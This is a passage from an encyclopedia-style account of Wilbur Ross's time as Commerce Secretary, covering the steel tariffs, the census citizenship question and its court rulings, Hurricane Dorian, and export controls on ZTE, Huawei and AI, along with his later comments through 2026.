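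- Mary Amiti of the New York Fed, with Stephen Redding and David Weinstein, used customs data to ask who paid. Their 2020 paper found that American buyers bore almost all of the cost of most of the tariffs. Steel was an exception. After a year, foreign steelmakers had cut their prices enough to absorb about half the tariff.

A 2% rise in production raises capacity use by about 1.5 percentage points, or a fifth of the improvement Ross reported. The comparison is rough, because the commission averaged four years and the tariffs may have had a larger effect in early 2019, before the exemption for Canada. But it suggests that much of the recovery would have happened without the tariffs. The tariffs helped steelmakers, but they seem to have cost other manufacturers more than steelmakers gained, and the argument in Ross's report did not account for those manufacturers' importance to national security.

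### The tariffs in 2026, and Ross's later views

President Joe Biden kept the tariffs, with more exemptions. Trump ended the country exemptions in March 2025 and doubled the main rate to 50% that June, except for Britain. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 Tariffs on Steel and Aluminum* (2026), 50% was still the main rate in September 2026, with lower rates for many products made from the metals. Steel imports fell 21% by value in 2025, and steel imports from Canada fell 37%. Aluminum production has been harder to revive. In July 2026 Trump said that domestic production was still insufficient and ordered a program of import benefits for companies that invest in American smelters (Singh, *Trump says he signed proclamation to adjust tariffs on aluminum imports*, 2026).

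In February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the global tariffs Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers law (Froman, 2026, *Trump’s New Tariffs*). The ruling left the Section 232 tariffs in place.

Ross praised the second Trump administration's tariff policy in July 2025, after it reached deals with the European Union and Japan. In an interview for *Don’t let EU, Japan deals lull you into a sense of security* (Pringle, 2025), he estimated a 40% to 50% chance that China had decided against a deal for the time being. He thought a return to the highest tariffs would "pretty well eliminate Chinese exports to us". He said it was now clear that any real trade war "would just be with China".

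That last prediction was wrong. Trade talks with Canada collapsed in August 2026, and Trump imposed separate 50% tariffs on Canadian goods under Section 338, a 1930 law against countries that discriminate against American trade. Canada retaliated. *PM Carney expects all Section 338 tariffs to be lifted* (Walsh, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Mark Carney wants any deal to remove those tariffs entirely. As of early December, Canadian officials hoped to reach a preliminary deal around the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15, according to *Canada eyes trade deal with Trump within two weeks* (Percival, 2026).

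Ross told Pringle (2026), in *Wilbur Ross led trade talks with Canada in Trump's first term*, that Canadians had "adopted a very negative attitude toward the U.S." and that it did not matter whether this was justified. *Wilbur Ross was Trump's first-term tariff hawk* (Gioino, 2026) reported that in October Ross complained that tariff refunds were giving importers "an extra profit", because they had already passed the cost on to their customers. That is a fair objection to the refunds, but in making it Ross conceded that American customers paid much of the tariff.

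### The citizenship question

The government uses the census to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states and to distribute federal money. Until 1950 it usually asked every household about citizenship or place of birth. Later it put the question only to a sample, because officials feared that asking everyone would keep immigrants from answering the census. Undercounting noncitizen households by as little as 2% would have cost some states federal funds.

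Ross began looking into the citizenship question soon after he took office. In a May 2017 email he wrote that he was "mystified" that his staff had not acted on his "months old request". They then tried to get the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration court office to ask for the data, without success. Ross contacted Attorney General Jeff Sessions, and on December 12, 2017 the Justice Department sent the Census Bureau a formal request.

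The letter, which Commerce staff had helped shape, said the Justice Department needed citizenship data for every census block to enforce the Voting Rights Act. That law protects minority voters, and lawsuits under it often depend on how many citizens of voting age live in a district. The Census Bureau's experts thought that existing government records would supply better data at lower cost. They offered to meet with the Justice Department to discuss this, but it declined.

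Ross announced on March 26, 2018, that he would use both the records and the question. He wrote that the need for accurate data outweighed fears of a lower response. He told Congress that month that he was responding "solely" to the Justice Department, according to WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*. In June, after states and cities had sued, he disclosed in a memo added to the court record that he had been considering the question since early 2017 and had asked whether the Justice Department would request it.

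Judge Jesse Furman blocked the question on January 15, 2019, after a trial in New York. He found that Ross had committed a "veritable smorgasbord" of rule violations and that his stated voting-rights reason was a pretext. He did not find that the challengers had proved discrimination. Furman decided the case without Ross's deposition, which the Supreme Court had put on hold.

### Why a permissible choice still failed

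When the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Department of Commerce v. New York* on June 27, 2019, Chief Justice John Roberts sided with one group of justices on one part of the case and a different group on the other.

Roberts and the four other conservative justices held that the Constitution allows a citizenship question and that Ross had enough evidence to choose one. The experts disagreed with Ross, but nobody could be sure how many people the question would deter. The choice between reasonable options under uncertainty "was the secretary's to make", Roberts wrote, as quoted by Courthouse News. On this point he overruled Furman.

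Roberts, joined by the four liberal justices, held that Ross had not given his real reason for adding the question. Judges normally accept an agency's stated reason even if officials also had political motives. But voting rights was the only reason Ross had offered, and the record showed that his department had searched for it. Ross had started work on the question a week into his tenure and had shown no sign of interest in voting rights. Roberts concluded that the reason "seems to have been contrived".

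The two holdings are compatible. A judge can decide that an official was free to make a choice and still be unable to review it properly because the official has not given the real reason for it. Roberts sent the decision back to Ross, who could in theory have tried again with an honest reason.

Justice Clarence Thomas and two colleagues objected that the Court was inviting challengers to attack any policy by questioning officials' sincerity. They had a point, since officials often settle on a policy first and collect arguments afterward. The census case was unusual because the search for a justification left a long paper trail and produced only one reason. The ruling also gives future officials some incentive to put less in writing.

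Ross's real reason remains uncertain. Files that surfaced in May 2019 showed that Thomas Hofeller, a Republican redistricting strategist who had died the year before, had studied how citizenship data could help his party draw districts. The challengers said he had helped devise the voting-rights argument. The Justice Department denied that his study had played any part in its request, and the Supreme Court did not rely on the files.

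The administration had to print the census forms within days. It said on July 2 that it would print them without the citizenship question, but Trump contradicted this the next day. On July 11 he gave up on adding the question and ordered agencies to share their existing citizenship records instead.

### Contempt and the inspector general

On July 17, 2019, the House voted 230 to 198 to hold Ross and Attorney General William Barr in contempt for withholding subpoenaed documents about the census citizenship question. Trump had claimed executive privilege over the documents. Some accounts give the date as June, when the House Oversight Committee voted. The House vote was not a finding that Ross had lied. Ross called it a "PR stunt", and the Justice Department did not act on it.

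In July 2021, Peggy Gustafson, the Commerce Department's inspector general, told congressional leaders that Ross had "misrepresented the full rationale" for the citizenship question in two House hearings in March 2018. Some accounts confuse her with the Justice Department's inspector general. The Justice Department had declined to prosecute Ross while Trump was still president. Ross had told the House Oversight Committee in March 2019 that he had never intentionally misled Congress. Gustafson's finding is strong evidence that his testimony was misleading, but a prosecutor would also have had to prove that he intended to mislead Congress.

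### Hurricane Dorian

On September 1, 2019, Trump wrongly said that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama. The Birmingham office of the National Weather Service, which is part of the Commerce Department, promptly told the public that it did not. Five days later the service's parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), issued an unsigned statement that backed Trump and faulted the Birmingham office. The New York Times reported that Ross had threatened to fire senior NOAA staff unless they disowned the Birmingham message. The department denied that he had threatened to fire anyone over the forecasts. Gustafson investigated and concluded in 2020 that the department had run a "flawed process" that did not involve NOAA enough and worked against the weather service's interests. She complained to Ross that his department was blocking publication of her full report with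 vague claims of privilege.

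## Commerce Secretary: export controls on Huawei and emerging technologies

Besides using tariffs to keep foreign steel out of the United States, Ross used export controls to keep American technology away from certain foreign buyers, above all Chinese ones. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls. During his four years as secretary, they went from a technical specialty to a central part of American policy toward China.

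### How export controls work

BIS licenses exports of commercial goods, software and technical knowledge that also have military uses, along with some less sensitive military items. Its rules apply to American items anywhere in the world, so a Dutch company that resells an American chip to China may need a BIS license. The rules also cover foreign-made items that contain enough controlled American content or are produced directly from certain American technology. Most American exports don't need a license. The requirement depends on the item, the destination and the buyer.

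The Entity List restricts exports to particular buyers. To add an organization, officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the rule that listed Huawei. A committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides. It can add a company by majority vote, but must vote unanimously to remove one.

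A listing requires suppliers to get a license before sending the company anything that BIS rules cover, but the company can still buy foreign goods that fall outside the rules. BIS applied a "presumption of denial" to Huawei, which meant that it would refuse a license unless the supplier gave it a good reason to grant one.

The government can list a company that has not been convicted of anything. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, so Ross did not have to meet the standard that his census question had failed. BIS does not have to invite comments before listing a company, and the company can't sue on the usual ground that the decision was arbitrary.

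Three other restrictions are easy to confuse with the Entity List.

| Restriction | What it stops | Example under Ross |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entity List | Sending controlled items to a named organization without a license | Huawei, 2019 |
| Denial order | Taking any part in an export under BIS rules with a company that has broken them | ZTE, 2018 |
| Control on a technology | Sending that technology to most countries without a license, whoever the buyer is | Software for analyzing satellite images, 2020 |
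| Ban on domestic transactions | Certain dealings inside the United States with a foreign technology company | TikTok and WeChat, 2020 |

### ZTE

In March 2017 ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecom equipment, agreed to pay $1.19 billion for illegally shipping equipment to Iran and North Korea and misleading investigators. BIS also imposed a seven-year denial order but suspended it, as a kind of probation.

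BIS activated the order on April 15, 2018. ZTE had told the government that it was disciplining the employees responsible, but it had paid them full bonuses, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018). "This egregious behavior cannot be ignored," Ross said. ZTE depended on Qualcomm for chips and on other American companies for optical parts, and its phones ran Google's Android. By May 10 it had suspended its major operations, Fortune (2018) reported.

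Three days later Trump tweeted that he and President Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast", because of the jobs lost in China, and that he had told the Commerce Department to do it. The White House then said, according to WSVN, that Trump expected Ross "to exercise his independent judgment", but the tweet seemed to have left him little room to do so.

In June Ross announced a new settlement under which ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replaced its whole board and senior leadership. ZTE also had to keep a compliance team chosen by BIS for ten years, and BIS imposed a new denial order, suspended for the same period. BIS lifted the ban in July, as the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018) records. "We still retain the power to shut them down again," Ross said in an interview quoted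 in Bloomberg's *China's ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018).

The terms were severe, and Ross could fairly say that no company had faced closer monitoring. The reversal still did some damage, because other Chinese companies could conclude that BIS penalties were open to bargaining. In April his department had called the denial order a regulatory matter unrelated to trade. A month later Trump was discussing it with Xi, while the two governments were negotiating over tariffs and Trump wanted Chinese help with North Korea. The Senate voted in June to restore the ban, but Congress dropped that provision from the final defense bill, which also contained the Export Control Reform Act.

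In *Prepared Remarks for Secretary Wilbur Ross* (2018), written for BIS's annual conference that May, Ross drew a different lesson from the case. He said it proved that China still depended on American technology in a number of areas. Chinese officials could draw the same conclusion, which gave them a strong reason to end that dependence.

### The Huawei listing

On May 16, 2019, BIS added Huawei, the world's largest telecom equipment maker, and 68 of its affiliates in 26 countries and territories to the Entity List. BIS included the affiliates because it thought Huawei would otherwise buy through them.

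The published grounds for the export controls on Huawei concerned Iran. Federal prosecutors in New York had charged the company with 13 counts, including violating sanctions on Iran and obstructing the investigation. Huawei pleaded not guilty. The Iran charges were enough to meet the legal test for the controls, but they don't explain why Huawei mattered so much to Washington. In public, the administration mostly warned that China could use the company's 5G equipment for spying.

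Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the U.S. Department of Commerce* (2019) called the decision "in no one's interest" and predicted that it would affect tens of thousands of American jobs. Rural American phone companies had a more immediate problem, because some of their networks ran on Huawei equipment. Four days after the listing, BIS issued a 90-day general license that let suppliers maintain existing networks and phones. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Issues Limited Exemptions on Huawei Products* (2019), Ross said the license would give operators "time to make other arrangements". BIS kept extending the license, and it lasted almost 15 months.

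At the G20 summit at the end of June, Trump said American companies could sell more to Huawei. Two weeks later Ross told BIS's 2019 conference that his department would issue licenses where there was no threat to national security. He added that Huawei was still on the list and that the presumption of denial still applied, which left suppliers to work out how this fitted with the promise of licenses.

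### One chip order

The Entity List had a large gap. For example, HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company, could design a phone processor with American software and order a million from a foundry (a contract chip factory) in Taiwan. The foundry could make them on American machines and ship them to Huawei in China.

| Date | What the foundry could do |
| --- | --- |
| May 16, 2019: listing | Keep shipping. A Taiwanese chip with little American content generally fell outside BIS rules. |
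| May 20, 2019: general license | Keep shipping. The license helped only with existing networks and phones, so an American company still needed its own license to sell Huawei a new chip. |
| July 2019: policy after the G20 | Keep shipping. An American competitor now had some hope of a license. |
| May 15, 2020: first foreign-chip rule | Finish chips already in production and ship them before September 14. Any new order needed a license. |
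| August 17, 2020: second foreign-chip rule | The same for this order. But Huawei could no longer switch to another company's standard chip, because that now needed a license too if the maker relied on American software or technology. |
| After September 14, 2020 | Ship nothing without a license. |

The May 2020 rule extended an older one, the foreign-produced direct product rule. Under the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), a foreign-made chip came under American jurisdiction if Huawei or a listed affiliate had designed it and the factory used certain American equipment essential to making it. The maker also had to know that the chip was going to a listed Huawei company. Almost every advanced foundry used such equipment. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, Ross accused Huawei of stepping up its efforts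 to get around the listing, a rather loaded description of buying chips that the 2019 rules had left legal.

Under the August rule, BIS treated foreign chips made with American technology the same as comparable American chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology*. Until then, the controls had been harder on American sellers than on their foreign competitors. Ross had worried about this in July 2019, when he said he did not want to "just transfer revenue from the U.S. to foreign firms". BIS had listed 46 Huawei affiliates the previous August, and it added another 38 on the day it announced the new rule, bringing the total to 152.

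The Taiwanese foundry TSMC, Huawei's main supplier of advanced chips, confirmed that it did not plan to ship to Huawei after September 14, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments In September*. Other sales to Huawei continued. Between November 2020 and April 2021, a period spanning Ross's departure, BIS approved 113 licenses for sales to Huawei worth about $61 billion, according to records that a House committee released in October 2021. The licenses capped what suppliers could sell, and actual sales were probably much lower. Even so, BIS clearly applied the presumption of denial less strictly than its wording suggested.

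### What happened to Huawei

Andy Purdy, a Huawei executive in the US, told Northam (2020) that the government was trying to "drive Huawei out of existence in the name of security". If that was the aim, it failed. Huawei's revenue was $138 billion in 2020, according to *U.S. Restrictions on Huawei Technologies* (Gallagher, 2022). It fell by more than a quarter in 2021, when Huawei could no longer get chips for its best phones and had sold its budget brand, Honor. By 2024 revenue was back to $124 billion. Most of the remaining gap is due to the exchange rate, since revenue in yuan was only about 3% lower than in 2020.

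The think tank ITIF, the source of the 2024 figure, argues in *Backfire* (2025) that the controls helped Huawei and hurt American companies. It wants the government to apply such controls jointly with allies or not at all. Judging by the chip order, the claim about American companies seems stronger, since for a year foreign factories could sell what American ones could not. The revenue figures show that Huawei survived, but they are weaker evidence that the controls helped it, because nobody knows how large it would have become with TSMC still making its chips.

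The controls set Huawei back by at least one generation of chips, but they also gave it a strong reason to build up a Chinese supplier. Huawei's top phone in late 2020 had a processor that TSMC made with a 5-nanometer process (smaller numbers mean newer, denser chips). In 2023 Huawei surprised Washington with a phone whose 7-nanometer processor came from SMIC, a Chinese foundry. Ross's department had put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, but it reserved its strictest treatment for equipment needed only for chips of 10 nanometers or below. SMIC reached 7 nanometers with equipment that could also make older chips.

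### Bans inside the United States

Export controls could not stop an American phone company from buying Huawei equipment, so Trump signed a separate order in May 2019, on the day the department announced the Huawei listing. He declared a national emergency over foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American communications technology, as the Congressional Research Service's *Huawei and U.S. Law* explains. The order let the Commerce Secretary block the purchase and use inside the country of communications technology linked to those adversaries. Ross promised interim regulations by mid-October 2019. His department published them on January 19, 2021, his last full day in office.

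The administration moved faster against two Chinese apps. In August 2020 Trump ordered bans on transactions with TikTok's owner and with WeChat, and left Ross to define which transactions were covered. Ross announced in September that American app stores would have to drop both apps. Federal judges blocked the bans before they took effect. In the WeChat case, the reason was the ban's effect on users' freedom of speech. President Biden withdrew the orders in 2021. Ross had far more freedom to block American companies' chip sales to Huawei than to block Americans' app downloads.

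### Artificial intelligence

The department's first large action on AI was a request for advice. The Export Control Reform Act requires the government to identify and control emerging technologies that are "essential to the national security." In November 2018 BIS published a notice listing 14 areas it might consider, including biotechnology, quantum computing, robotics and AI. Under AI it listed neural networks, computer vision, speech recognition, language processing and specialized chips, which together make up most of the field. BIS asked companies and researchers which parts of these areas mattered for security and how to define them, but the notice imposed no controls.

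The Entity List was quicker to use, because BIS only had to name the buyers. In October 2019 it added 28 Chinese organizations to the list over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Most were police agencies, but eight were companies, including SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, which made facial recognition software, and iFlytek, which specialized in speech recognition. BIS said the organizations were implicated in a campaign of mass detention and high-technology surveillance. Megvii objected that only about 1% of its 2018 revenue had come from Xinjiang.

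BIS based these listings on human rights, which it treated as a foreign policy interest. The listings made it harder for the companies to buy American chips for training their systems, but did not stop anyone from reading published American research or using freely available software, which generally falls outside BIS rules.

In January 2020 BIS finally imposed a control specifically on AI software, requiring a license to send certain programs for analyzing satellite and aerial images to any country except Canada. The control was very narrow. It covered software that let a user pick out examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house, standardized those images and used them to train a neural network to find more. A program was covered only if it had all of the listed features.

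Critics thought this was much too little. In June 2021 the staff of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, faulted the department for failing to identify the technologies as the 2018 law required. BIS had added more than 30 controls on new technologies by the end of 2020, but most came from agreements with other countries, and BIS would probably have adopted those without the law. The only notable control on AI itself was the one on satellite software.

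BIS had good reasons to go slowly. The 2018 law requires it to consider whether a technology is already available abroad and whether a control would hurt American research. Neural networks were already available abroad, and a rule against exporting them would have hurt American research. In October 2022 the Biden administration chose a more workable target, restricting the advanced chips used to train AI and the equipment for making them. Only a few companies can make those chips, and they can't be copied from a published paper the way an algorithm can.

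Other parts of Ross's department worked on AI without trying to restrict it. In August 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a plan for AI standards that named nine areas of work, including safety. That month the patent office asked the public whether its rules suited AI inventions. In April 2020 it rejected an application that named an AI system called DABUS as the inventor, because an inventor must be human, and an appeals court later agreed. The office also found that yearly AI patent applications had doubled between 2002 and 2018, to more than 60,000.

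It is unclear how much of this interested Ross personally. He did not mention artificial intelligence by name in his May 2018 remarks, his November 2018 speech on competitiveness or his July 2019 speech on export controls. He said nothing about AI safety in any of them, or in his 2025 interviews about chips and rare earths.

### Ross's argument, and the industry's

Ross made a general case for protecting technology. "Economic security determines national security, and technology will determine future economic security," he told a business forum in November 2018, in *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Wilbur L. Ross* (2018). He had used the first of these claims to defend the steel tariffs. He accused China of forcing companies to hand over technology, stealing it through hacking, and paying uneconomical prices for stakes in promising firms.

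In July 2019 Ross also argued that civilian and military technologies were becoming harder to tell apart and that China had a policy of moving technology from one to the other, so a sale that looked commercial could strengthen the Chinese military. He said it was wrong for a company to trade sensitive source code for access to a foreign market, "however lucrative that market might be".

The premise that economic strength is a form of national security also supports the case against export controls, because a control that drives customers away from American companies would then weaken national security. The chip-equipment trade group SEMI made roughly this argument to Ross in 2020. Its president, Ajit Manocha, warned in a letter quoted by Evertiq that broader controls would discourage investment and lead foreign companies to design their products without American technology.

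Ross accepted part of this. He told the 2018 BIS conference that controls must not damage American innovation, and in 2019 he said the department tried to get other countries to adopt the important ones. But his two principles give no way to decide a particular case, which depends on how quickly the buyer could find or build a substitute. Ross gave no estimate of this in his speeches, for Huawei or any other buyer.

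### China's sanctions and Ross's later warnings

On July 23, 2021, six months after Ross left office, China imposed sanctions on him and six other American people and organizations in response to American sanctions on Chinese officials over Hong Kong. It was China's first use of a law against foreign sanctions that it had passed the month before. The foreign ministry did not explain what the sanctions would involve or why it had picked Ross. The most obvious possible reason is his record on Huawei.

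Ross has since said more about trade with China than about chips. In April 2025 Forbes (2025) asked him about new restrictions on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. He replied, "That's a whole complicated issue," then discussed tariffs and the need to enforce any deal with China. He did not say whether Nvidia should be able to sell the chip. The administration let sales resume that summer in return for a share of the revenue.

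By October 2025 China was using its own export controls, requiring licenses for rare earths, the metals used in magnets, fighter jets and chips. It had about 90% of the world's capacity to refine them. Roytburg (2025) interviewed Ross for *‘Rare earths are a very useful weapon for China’*, whose title quotes him. Ross described the licenses as disguised rationing and thought some American factories would probably shut down if the standoff continued. American manufacturers now depended on a Chinese supplier, much as ZTE had depended on American ones.

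When asked about tighter limits on AI chips, Ross was wary. He said an embargo "could very well be interpreted as an act of war" and that China might respond by blockading Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips.

On December 2, 2026, Ross warned of severe consequences if the US loosened its chip controls and gave China too much access to advanced semiconductors (Bennett, 2026, *US could face ‘severe’ consequences in China’s ‘relentless’ push for chip dominance*). The emphasis is different from 2025, but the two positions are compatible, since someone can oppose both a total embargo and the relaxing of existing limits.

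People in Washington argued that week more about whether anyone was enforcing the rules than about what the rules should be. On November 16 the Commerce Department had begun requiring licenses for advanced chips going to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, because the chips might end up in China. The Chinese foreign ministry called this economic coercion, according to Xinhua's *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026). Bloomberg's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, promised tighter controls if chips had reached China.

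The day after Ross's warning, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had followed the rules. The committee authorized a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the current commerce secretary, in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

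The enforcement problem dates back to at least 2019. In his July speech that year, Ross said BIS had made more than 2,000 checks since 2017 on where American technology had ended up. In about a quarter of them, inspectors found a violation or could not confirm that the buyer had followed the rules.
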